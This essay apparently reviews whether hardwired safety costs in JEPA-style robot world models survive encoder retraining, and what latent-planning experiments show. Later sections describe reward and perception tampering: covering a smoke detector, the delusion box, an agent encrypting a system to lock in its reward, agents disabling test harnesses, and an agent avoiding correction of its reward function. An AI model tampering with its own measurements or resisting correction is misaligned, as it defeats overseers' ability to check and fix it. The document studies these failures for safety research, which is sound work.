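Even if the encoder never changes again, the rule can fail because the vector lacks information the rule needs. If two scenes have the same vector, so that Enc(x₁) = Enc(x₂), any formula that reads only the vector gives them the same cost. A robot that clears tables may encode a glass of water and a glass of clear drain cleaner identically, because the difference never mattered to anything it had to predict or do.

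In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. JEPAs may be especially prone to losing such differences because they leave out unpredictable detail by design.

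One experiment by Klindt and colleagues suggests how such an omission might look. They built a world with eight variables and gave the encoder fewer than eight coordinates. The encoder recovered about as many variables as it had coordinates and recovered the rest poorly, rather than blurring all eight a little. What determines which variables it keeps is still an open question. This result is a problem for guardrails because a representation can capture most facts very well and still contain almost no information about the one that the rule is about.

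The vector may also contain the fact without anyone knowing where. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the two objects, changing it to correct the cup's position can also shift the knife. When the mixture is linear, engineers can undo it with labelled examples. They record scenes in which they know the distance from the knife's blade to the nearest person, and fit a weighted sum of coordinates that predicts this distance.

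That works for distances, which anyone can measure. Byrnes argues in the comments on his essay that labelling latent vectors is potentially much harder than labelling video, because a vector may include how the agent conceives of a scene as well as what is in it. For example, if a person feels physically well but is psychologically distressed, he suggests that the right label would be a low cost when the agent's representation is about the person's physical state and a high cost when it is about their psychological state. A human rater can't tell which state the representation is about by looking at several hundred numbers.

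These failures need different repairs. Translating the formula into new coordinates can help if the representation has moved, and better labels or search can help if the fact is present but nobody can find it. If the fact is absent, the engineers need a different encoder or another sensor. The thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) similarly argues that the older literature treats a range of problems of differing difficulty as one.

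### Goals that refer to an outdated model

That literature began well before JEPAs. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose programmers define its goal over the states of a model they understand. This model is the agent's "ontology", its inventory of what exists. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may have no meaning there, much as a goal about the movement of atoms has no obvious meaning in a quantum description that doesn't mention atoms.

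De Blanc proposes translating the agent's goal from its old model to its new one. If U assigns a value to each state of the old model, and φ maps states of the new model to states of the old one, then U(φ(s)) assigns a value to each new state s. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five positions. A search program looks for maps between the two models that let each simulate the other as closely as possible, including what the agent would see. It maps the new right-hand end to the old one and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

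In the knife example, φ is the reverse rotation, and IC(φ(s)) gives the dangerous scene a cost of 4 again. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. The corridor also makes the search easy because the agent can see when it has reached an end.

Later work addresses how to attach a goal to a learned model. The standard example is an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. Programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of ("unknown substrate"), or they may know but still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model ("unknown representation"). According to the LessWrong page *ontology identification*, no general rule extracts the number of diamonds from an arbitrary program that predicts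 camera images well. The page also predicts that developers would meet the problem long before an agent discovered new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Retraining an encoder can also change how a model represents them.

Guardrails about people are harder, because nobody has a definition of people as precise as four carbon bonds. *The Pointers Problem* describes human values as functions of variables in people's own models of the world, such as whether a stranger is happy or whether a smile is really a grimace. Such a variable may correspond to nothing in another model, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. But according to the essay, many concepts do carry over. A mind quite unlike ours could still discover trees, because the pattern recurs and examining one tree helps predict others.

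In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when this is guaranteed. Suppose two models make the same predictions about some observations, and each contains a variable that explains everything the observations have in common. The first model's variable must be a function of the second's if and only if each observation alone determines the first model's variable. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, because it can be measured from any large enough part of the gas, and well-separated parts are independent once the temperature is known.

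By this test, a rule about room temperature should carry over to nearly any good model. The presence of a person comes fairly close to passing when face, voice and outline each reveal it. It fails when someone is kneeling half hidden behind a table and only one of those clues is left, which is also when the robot most needs the rule. Wentworth and Lorell also note that variables of this kind do not always exist. The theorem only establishes that a translation exists, so engineers would still have to find it.

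### Is "immutable" just very slow?

In the comments on his own essay, Byrnes asked whether self-supervised learning would keep changing the latent variables that a supposedly immutable module has to read. He wrote, "I'm confused about how this is supposed to work."

Roman Leventov, who had argued that an immutable module is one that learns very slowly, extended this idea to the modules around it. Engineers can also set a very low learning rate for the world model, so that the critic, interpretability tools and people's understanding of the system could keep up with its changes closely enough to stay aligned with them. He proposed that the more abstract levels of the world model should hardly change within one product version, and perhaps not much over any five-year period, which he considers the minimum realistic time for people in general to adjust to a new kind of mind.

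This answers Byrnes's question, but it replaces a fixed cost with one that engineers must maintain. If the latent space in the knife example rotates by only one degree a month, the dangerous scene still has a cost of about 3.7 after ten months. After thirty months the cost is 2.3, and shortly after the fiftieth it is zero, well within Leventov's five years. Slow learning gives engineers more time, but they still have to notice the drift and correct it.

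Leventov's proposal would also make the design less attractive. De Blanc writes that an agent with a fixed ontology is "not a very powerful agent", and researchers close to LeCun are already building world models that adapt after training. A company under commercial pressure seems unlikely to keep its model nearly unchanged for five years. The proposal looks more practical if it applies only to the encoder, or to the part of the encoder that the guardrails use.

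### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is for the intrinsic cost to use raw sensor readings and bypass the encoder. This works for a battery or a force limit, but not for rules about people. Even for the battery, the remedy is only partial, because a planner has to score future states, which sensors can't measure. LeCun's world model predicts latent vectors, so a learned component must estimate the charge at the end of a plan from one of these vectors. Engineers can at least check this component easily by comparing its predictions with later sensor readings.

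Freezing the encoder makes IC(Enc(x)) a fixed function of the sensor data. The world model can keep learning how actions change the state, since the encoder no longer changes the vectors it has to predict. But the configurator can no longer adjust perception for a task, and the robot can't learn to distinguish things that its encoder confuses. An encoder that gives drain cleaner and water the same vector will always do so, just as Byrnes's frozen classifier keeps its errors.

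The engineers could instead let the encoder learn and refit the formula after every update. If they keep old recordings, they need no new labels. They can run the recorded images through both encoders and fit the map φ from the new vectors to the old ones. In the two-coordinate example, the two scenes in the table are enough to recover the rotation exactly. Zhang and colleagues transfer classifiers between models in this way, using a map of about 147,000 numbers for vectors of length 384.

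The fit is imperfect, though. It explained between 84% and 89% of the variation for the toys and for different cameras on a car, but only 49% in one comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These models had learned from different views or differently processed images, so successive versions of one encoder might match better. More seriously, the fit is averaged over all frames. If a knife comes close to a person in one of every ten thousand recorded frames, the map could get all of those frames wrong with hardly any effect on its overall score. Engineers who refit a guardrail should therefore also keep a collection of dangerous scenes and reject any update that lowers the cost assigned to them.

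The remaining option is to train named variables into the representation. A second term in the training loss could penalize the squared difference between the first coordinate and a measured closeness of blade to person. For the knife scene, with a target of 0.9, this term is zero before the rotation and (−0.1 − 0.9)² = 1 after it, so rotating the representation now changes the loss. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) describes a model of this sort, which ties the difference between two latent vectors to the change in the robot's joint angles. Joint angles are easy to use because the robot measures them continuously. For variables involving people, someone has to provide the measurements and choose in advance which variables to name, and the coordinate is only reliable for scenes like those in the training data.

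*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs less supervision. It uses pairs of observations in which some things stay the same, such as the position of a cube, while others vary, such as the lighting and the camera angle. The paper proves that a JEPA can then separate the stable part of the state from the varying part, although the coordinates can still rotate within each. This rotation would not affect a cost based on distances within one part, but it would break a rule about a single coordinate. The pairs must also vary enough, because if lighting and camera angle always change together, some combination of the two may look just like stable content.

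Zheng and colleagues go further and recover the individual variables without labels, up to their order and sign. In a vector of length d, the variable a rule needs could then be any of 2d signed coordinates, rather than any of infinitely many directions, and a few labelled scenes could identify the right one. This step is necessary because a flipped sign turns 0.9 into −0.9 and the cost into zero. The method assumes that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. With raw pixels, that looks doubtful for a cup and a knife that can each be anywhere in the picture, since either one can affect every pixel.

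### Which costs can be hardwired

A cost is strictly hardwired only if no learned component comes between the sensor and the cost value. Costs for low battery, excessive force, dangerous heat and a tilted body qualify, as long as they apply to the present state. A formula that reads a frozen encoder is also fixed, but training determined part of what it measures. If the encoder keeps learning, engineers have to maintain any rule that relies on it, such as a rule about people.

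Curiosity is an intermediate case. Its formula measures the distance between a predicted vector and the actual one, so it still measures prediction error when the latent space rotates. Curiosity, which Byrnes considers a reason to seek power, is therefore more likely to keep working after retraining than a rule that protects people.

None of these costs is strictly hardwired during planning, because the agent can only score predictions at that stage. A force limit in the motor controller will stop the arm once it pushes too hard, regardless of what the encoder and world model have learned. But the planner depends on both of them to avoid such a push in the first place.

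## How costs on learned representations behave in planning experiments

Researchers have built planners that resemble LeCun's design, though their cost is usually much simpler than his. The planner receives a picture of the desired result and looks for actions whose predicted latent state is close to the picture's encoding. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses this kind of planning to illustrate how LeCun's architecture would work in robotics. These experiments mostly measure whether the agent reaches its goal, but they also show what can happen when a fixed formula takes a learned representation as input.

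### From a goal image to a number

V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta for controlling robot arms, is a good example. As *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes it, planning goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal image into latent representations. Each is a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, or about 360,000 numbers in total.
2. The planner samples candidate actions, which change the gripper's position, angle and opening.
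3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the resulting latent representation, ẑ.
4. The planner subtracts the goal's representation, z*, from ẑ, number by number, and adds up the sizes of the differences. This sum is the L1 distance, ‖ẑ − z*‖₁, and it is the whole cost.
5. The planner keeps the candidates with the lowest cost, samples new ones around their average, and repeats this several times. Engineers call this search the cross-entropy method.
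6. The robot performs the first action, takes a new picture and starts again.

Other planners use the L2 distance, which squares the differences before adding them. This can change which plan the planner chooses. If one plan's predicted outcome differs from the goal by (3, 0, 0) and another's by (2, 1, 1), the L1 distances are 3 and 4, but the sums of squares are 9 and 6. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two distances in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* and found that L2 consistently worked better.

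Neither formula contains a term for cups, knives or grippers. A distance is more robust than a rule about one coordinate because rotating the latent space leaves it unchanged, but stretching the space changes it. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove that two world models can both predict perfectly and still differ in which of two goals is closer to the present state. This requires only that the two goals lie in different directions in the latent space. Stretching the space, like rotating it, leaves perfect predictions perfect, so the ratio between the two distances can be arbitrarily large.

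The same argument applies to one goal and two possible outcomes. Suppose the goal image shows the cup further to the left and the knife where it already is. Plan A leaves the cup 2 cm short and doesn't touch the knife, while plan B puts the cup in exactly the right place but pushes the knife 3 cm. If the representation has one coordinate per object, measured in centimetres, the costs are 2 and 3, so the robot chooses A. If a different training run stretches the cup's coordinate fivefold, the costs are 10 and 3, so the robot chooses B. In effect, training has set the knife's weight relative to the cup's, although in LeCun's design the configurator is supposed to set such weights.

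According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), people have written the planning cost by hand, after training, for every joint-embedding world model deployed so far. The paper proposes using the model's training objective instead. That would remove the mismatch between what the model learns and what the planner minimises, but also the only hand-written part of the cost.

### Robot arms in two laboratories

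V-JEPA 2-AC pairs a frozen video encoder with a world model trained on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm, with no rewards or task labels. The experiments used it to control Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with one uncalibrated camera per arm. They included ten trials of each task in each laboratory and compared the planner with Octo, which learns to imitate demonstrations.

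| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but people did some of the planning. For picking and placing, the team supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system switched from one to the next after a set number of steps.

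In one reaching test, the correct movement was 0.1 units to one side, but the cost was lowest at about 0.05, so the best-scoring action went only half as far as it should have. The robot can correct for this in reaching because it replans after every action. Small errors matter more in grasping, and the paper attributes failed cup grasps to slightly inaccurate actions that miss the rim. It traces another problem to the world model, which can't reliably infer which way a command will move the arm when the robot's base is out of view. The team tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. They did not test whether minimizing the cost would have selected good grasps if the predictions had been perfect.

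*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the model's successor, kept the L1 distance and used one frozen encoder for world models ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Success on a real robot arm rose with model size. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. Since the encoder and the distance measure stayed the same, the improvement must have come mainly from better predictions.

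Terver and colleagues found that models that predict long action sequences accurately can still fail at planning. The best models in their study succeeded 84% of the time in a simulated maze and 70% at Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, but only 25% to 31% in a simulated kitchen.

When the planner used only camera images, a simulated arm approached its goal and then oscillated, because small movements near the goal hardly change the latent vector. Adding the arm's own position readings helped, which supports using direct sensor readings in the cost wherever they exist. Encoders from the DINO family, trained on still images, did better than V-JEPA's video encoders, probably because the DINO encoders separate objects more sharply.

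### Was it the prediction or the distance?

In a simulator, researchers can carry out each plan the planner considered, encode the resulting image, and measure its distance from the goal. If these distances rank the plans better than the predicted distances did, the world model's predictions were at fault. If the ranking stays poor, the problem lies in the representation or the distance measure.

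In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether bad choices came from the predictions or the cost in two published planners, using 144 episodes of each task. In a maze task, a small search ended with at least one successful plan among its final candidates in 90% of episodes, but the lowest-cost plan succeeded in only 56%. They then scored the planner's choices on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. Replacing predicted outcomes with real ones improved the maze score from 0.61 to 0.06, so the predictions caused most of the bad choices. On Push-T, the same change improved the score only from 0.58 to 0.53, which suggests that the problem there was the latent distance used as the cost.

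None of this was visible in the success rate. With a larger search and replanning, the maze agent succeeded in 91% of episodes, even though the lowest-cost plan from that search was no more likely to work than a random plan from its final round (76% against 77%). By that round the search had discarded most of the bad plans, and replanning corrected many of the remaining mistakes.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the planner's own cost to score plans known to work. In 29 of 34 failures on Push-T with one model, the known solution had a lower cost than any plan the planner had tried, so the planner would have selected it if the search had found it. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's best candidate. In one case the model predicted that the chosen action would open a door, but the door stayed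 half open.

On Metaworld, the distance was reliable for real outcomes but not for predicted ones. Jia and colleagues found that a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time with real outcomes, but only 54% of the time with predicted outcomes, barely better than chance. Averaging the actions from similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

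The two studies can both be right about Push-T, although they seem to disagree because one attributes the problems to the distance and the other to the search. A distance can separate a correct solution from many poor ones and still be too coarse to rank the similar candidates that remain at the end of a search.

The Metaworld failures are more worrying for a guardrail than the missed solutions on Push-T. A robot that misses a good plan may just fail at its task. But if a harmful plan's predicted cost is low and its real cost is high, the plan passes the robot's own check and the robot carries it out. A longer search can make this more likely.

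### Distances that point the wrong way

Even with perfect predictions, an agent can move further from its goal while the latent distance to the goal shrinks. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied LeWorldModel, a small joint-embedding model that LeCun helped develop, in a simulated world of two rooms connected by a door. Singh encoded pictures of the agent in many positions and compared latent distances with real ones. Latent distance rose with real distance up to about 80 units, then levelled off and fell slightly beyond 120, so an agent far from its goal could lower its cost by moving away. In a reproduction of the model, the planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away, but only 26% of those 100 steps away. In 26 of the 37 failures at the longer distance, the agent finished further from the goal than it started.

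The encoder had kept the agent's position, since a simple linear formula could recover it almost perfectly from the latent vector. Singh then changed only the cost. Using the distance between recovered positions as the cost raised long-range success from 26% to 88%. Using a small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two frames raised it to 98%. This network was worse at estimating spatial distance, but it assigned a 24% higher cost to pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall than to equally distant pairs in the same room. The original cost was 4% lower for pairs across the wall.

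The order reversed on the weights that LeWorldModel's own developers released. The linear formula raised long-range success from 14% to 70%, while the learned cost raised it only to 34%. The learned cost had to score predicted states, which differed from encodings of real frames, but training it on predicted states as well did not close the gap.

Singh traces the main failure to the cost, and his evidence is strong for the one toy world he tested. Others have found the same pattern. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) maps LeWorldModel's cost and finds low regions far from the goal that trap the planner. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) finds that the cost can favour a position that looks similar to the goal but is on the wrong side of a wall. Such traps are a problem for LeCun's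 proposal to improve plans by following the slope of the cost. In Terver and colleagues' tests, planners that did this performed very well on Metaworld but very poorly on two-dimensional navigation, where they got stuck in local minima.

Singh's best long-range planner, with 80% success, had the highest prediction error of the models for which Singh gives one. Zholus and colleagues found that lower prediction error went with higher success, but their models all shared an encoder, so distances were comparable across models, whereas Singh's models each had their own latent space. Prediction error therefore seems a reasonable way to compare world models that share an encoder, but a poor way to compare planners with different encoders.

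Most of these costs also score only the last predicted state, whereas LeCun's formula sums the cost of every state in the plan. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang point out that a planner that replans early may never reach the state it scored. They found that scoring the state predicted for the next replanning step fixed the problem in Push-T and the two-room task, and that summing costs along the plan helped more broadly. Scoring only the last state is also a safety problem. If the household robot's goal image shows the bread knife in its block, carrying the knife past someone's face and carrying it around the table end in the same final image, so they get the same cost.

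A goal image also specifies things nobody meant to ask for. If the owner photographed the kitchen when it was empty, a person standing in the kitchen adds to the distance from the goal, and a plan that makes the person leave may score better.

### Building a critic into the distance

Singh repaired the cost after training. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, whose co-authors include LeCun, trained the encoder so that the ordinary distance would already be useful for planning. They wanted the distance d(s, g) between the encodings of a state and a goal to approximate the cost-to-go, where every step spent away from the goal costs 1. If the agent's next state is s′, this means roughly

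d(s, g) ≈ 1 + γd(s′, g)

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant steps count a little less. A state three steps from the goal should therefore be about 3 away from it in latent space. The recorded movements were random, so training gives much more weight to steps that turned out better than the current estimate. This pushes the estimate towards the best route in the data instead of the average one.

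The researchers tested planning in a room divided by a wall with a door, using data with small or large steps, and in mazes that were not in the training data. They also tried a distance that can be longer in one direction than in the other.

| How they trained the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with a term to prevent collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
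| Cost-to-go, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Cost-to-go, one-way distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Cost-to-go and prediction, one-way distance | 61% | 85% | 43% |

Shaping the space helped in most cases, though the ordinary distance did slightly worse in the maze. Destrade and colleagues conclude from the remaining failures that the learned values, which serve as the cost, are inaccurate, especially for states far from the goal. Training includes few examples that pair a goal with a distant state, and the signal from them is weak.

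The encoder serves as LeCun's critic, because the negative of the distance the planner computes is a learned value function. Designers could still call the cost hardwired, since the formula for the distance is fixed.

Sommer and Schilling trained a critic separately, on top of an encoder they left unchanged. With LeWorldModel and the same search method, the critic raised success on distant goals in the two-room world from 13% to 73%, but lowered it from 80% to 63% in a task with a two-jointed arm and a strict tolerance. A learned critic therefore helps where walls make the raw distance misleading, but can lower success where the raw distance already works. When they trained a planner to use the critic, they also found failures caused by the world model, which predicted that a cube would attach to the gripper after a missed grasp. Retraining the model on such failures reduced them.

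Cost-to-go is also the wrong measure for a guardrail. A knife a centimetre from someone's arm may be only one step from touching it, so a representation whose distances are trained to reflect the number of steps between states should place these two states close together.

### Enough information for the task, or for safety

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes representations that suffice for prediction from those that suffice for control, and describes value guidance as a way to get from the first to the second. Sufficiency for control does not guarantee safety, since an encoder good enough for clearing tables may still confuse water with drain cleaner. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained to predict only what a task requires may omit facts that matter for safety.

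An encoder can leave out such facts without any obvious sign of failure. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which training avoids collapse but the encoder still omits physical variables that planning needs. Directly training the encoder to predict some of these variables improves both prediction and planning, but someone has to choose them, and a robot's developers would probably think of position and speed well before the temperature of a drink.

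Wang and colleagues propose judging errors by whether they change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are allowed or which plan is safest. By this standard, a small error in the position of a hand may matter more than a large error in the colour of a mug, a difference that average prediction error doesn't capture. Engineers can test more directly whether a hazard is recoverable from the latent vector, much as Singh did for the agent's position, and then whether changing the hazard changes the planner's choice.

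The planning experiments are far from such tests. They involve short manipulation and navigation tasks, such as moving a cup, pushing a block or finding a door, and the goals in the simulated tasks are often only 25 to 100 steps away. None of the tasks involves a social drive, such as empathy or obedience, or requires the agent to protect a person. Success usually means being in the right place. In Zhang and Li's maze, wall and Push-T tasks, the score depends only on the last step, not on what happens along the way.

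The results are therefore decent evidence about whether a latent distance can guide a robot to a pictured arrangement of objects, but weak evidence about LeCun's social guardrails. They probably make the problem look easier than it is, because a cup's position has an exact definition and a simulator can check it. Empathy has no obvious goal image. A picture of a smiling patient wouldn't work, since the patients in Byrnes's drugged ward would match it.

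## Incentives to tamper with the perceptions a cost is computed from

A planner that minimises the distance to a goal image could bring that distance close to zero by holding a print of the image in front of its camera. The robots in the planning experiments had no such print, but any cost computed from perceptions has the same weakness. It depends on the output of the sensors and the encoder, which may be easier to change than the world.

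Perception tampering means lowering the measured cost by changing the sensors, encoder or inputs instead of the situation they represent. This and related tricks are often called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats. The rats pressed a button to stimulate themselves and neglected to eat.

### A fire and a smoke detector

Suppose a household robot computes the cost of a plan by adding the plan's effort to a fire term, which is 10 if there is a fire and 0 if there isn't. A small fire has started. Putting it out takes effort 3, while covering the smoke detector takes effort 1, and both bring the detector's reading to 0. The total cost of each plan depends on what information the robot uses to compute the fire term.

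| Plan | Term reads the detector | Term reads a world-model variable for fire | Term reads a variable trained only to predict the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Put out the fire | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cover the detector | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The robot does best by covering the detector if the cost term is computed from the detector's reading. It puts the fire out instead if the term is computed from a variable that represents the fire, because its world model predicts that covering the detector would leave the kitchen burning.

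The last column resembles the one before it because the engineers have again connected the cost to a variable inside the world model, perhaps labelled "fire". But they trained this variable only to match the detector's reading. If the training data included covered detectors, the most accurate prediction for a covered detector is 0, whether or not there is a fire. If the data included none, fire and reading always went together, so training did not favor a variable that tracks the fire over one that tracks the reading.

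Richer data can help by forcing the latent vector to represent the fire as well as the detector's reading. If the robot also senses heat, it needs to keep track of the fire to predict what it will sense. It also needs to if people sometimes uncover the detector again, because the next reading depends on whether the kitchen is still burning. The cost still has to be computed from the fire, though, and engineers who fitted its formula to scenes labelled by the detector would probably have based it on the reading.

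### Four ways to lower the reading

There are four ways for the chain from sensors through encoder to cost formula to go wrong in the agent's favour:

- The agent acts on a sensor. It covers the detector or turns the camera towards a clean part of the room.
- The agent acts on the inputs. It leaves the detector alone and replaces the signal on its way to the cost, for example with a recording from last week.
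- The agent alters the cost code, so that the formula returns 0 whatever it receives.
- Training changes the encoder so that it reports less danger. This requires no plan and no action by the agent.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, classify such failures by what the agent corrupts. If the reward function is fixed before the agent starts, the agent can corrupt the observation, the reward function or the reward signal it outputs. They distinguish corruption from error, since a reward function can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function register the job as done, much as Byrnes's robot does with its films.

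Another example is an automated system administrator that notices that one number in the computer's memory rises and falls exactly with its reward. It sets the number far above its normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it again. Calling a cost immutable doesn't prevent this, because "immutable" means only that training doesn't change the cost. The formula is still stored on a computer that the agent may be able to reach.

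Software agents already tamper in milder ways. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists reports of agents that disabled checks, leaked labels or falsified intermediate measurements. The paper focuses mainly on agents that rewrite their own supporting code, where one such change can persist and affect every later version.

### The delusion box

The classic theoretical treatment is by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. If the surroundings send the observation oₑ, the agent receives

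o = d(oₑ)

where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. The box stands for any means of controlling one's own inputs.

Consider first an agent that receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than p per step. Not using it is worth less than pr̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

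p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will do so once it is two-thirds sure of the box. If it expects 0.9, it may need to be 91% sure.

Computing the cost inside the agent, as LeCun's design does, doesn't remove the incentive to tamper if that cost still depends on observations. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose goal is written into its own code as a function of its observations. This agent uses the box too, once it is confident enough that the box exists and faking the right observations takes fewer steps than producing them honestly.

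Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box cuts it off from things it has yet to learn. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box constantly to feed itself a predictable sequence.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The agents are idealised reasoners that no computer could run, and the argument assumes they have explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

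### Scoring the model instead of the observation

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing utility, which corresponds to negative cost, in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past observations and actions, then computes utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and that belief satisfies him, rather than anything he currently sees or hears.

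In one of his examples, the agent can see a switch that may change at random every fourth step. The agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to overwrite what it sees, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

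This agent distinguishes the switch from its view of the switch because, in training, the view returned to its earlier value whenever the agent turned the box on and off again. Something behind the box must have stored that value. An agent would need the same kind of evidence to learn a fire variable.

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates the idea with two examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that the designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and their description may not match anything in that model. In a fully predictable world, the agent has no further use for observations once its model is accurate, so it has no reason to keep them undistorted, although it would gain nothing from the delusion box either. In a web page, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that an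 agent with an inaccurate model will fail in simpler ways first, as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

That is true of large errors. But the world model with the faulty fire variable predicts every sensor reading correctly, so nobody would notice the fault by checking the model's predictions.

### Judging plans by the present cost

Hibbard's proposal concerns the inputs to the cost. Everitt and Hutter describe a separate remedy for tampering with the cost code, which they call simulation optimisation. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the rewards it will receive,

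γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ again makes later steps count a little less. If it can rewrite its reward function to return the maximum every time, this sum becomes as large as possible. The alternative is to simulate each possible future and score it with the reward function the agent has now, Rₜ:

γRₜ(h₁) + γ²Rₜ(h₂) + γ³Rₜ(h₃) + …

Here hₖ is the simulated history up to step k. Rewriting the function no longer helps, because the rewritten version isn't used to compute the score. A future with a burning kitchen and a rewritten fire term still has a cost of 10 under the present formula.

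LeCun's planner already applies the current intrinsic cost to predicted states, rather than predicting the cost module's future output. This is an advantage of the design.

The critic, by contrast, learns from costs that the cost module has recorded. Suppose a fault makes the module return 0 whenever the robot's computer restarts. The memory then holds low costs after each restart, and the critic learns to forecast low costs for states that lead to a restart. The planner may start to favour those states even though its intrinsic term is correct. Engineers could avoid this by recomputing the old costs from the stored states with the current formula before training the critic, provided the stored states are accurate.

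Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this classification with a more careful analysis. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, with squares for decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows showing what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists, so the diagrams can only rule incentives out.

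The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. It becomes correct if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1.

| How the agent plans | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Switches both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
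| Uses its present reward function, and foresees that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function, and ignores the effect of changes on its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues use the term "current-reward-function optimisation" for the use of the present reward function. It stops the agent from giving itself easy rewards, but the middle row shows that it can also make the agent protect a mistake in that function. LeCun's planning cycle looks closer to the last row. The planner scores a whole sequence of actions as if the robot would carry it out, even though the robot will replan after the first action, perhaps with a different cost. That would make the robot less likely to resist engineers who want to correct a guardrail.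 A critic or world model that had learned how corrections change the robot's later behaviour could bring the resistance back.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), summarising a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, mentions that an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may modify itself simply out of indifference. Such an agent also has no reason to protect its cost from accidents or hackers.

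These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not future reward functions. For the agent that foresees changes to the function, they also assume that the agent learns nothing about its surroundings from a change. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to see how the user reacts.

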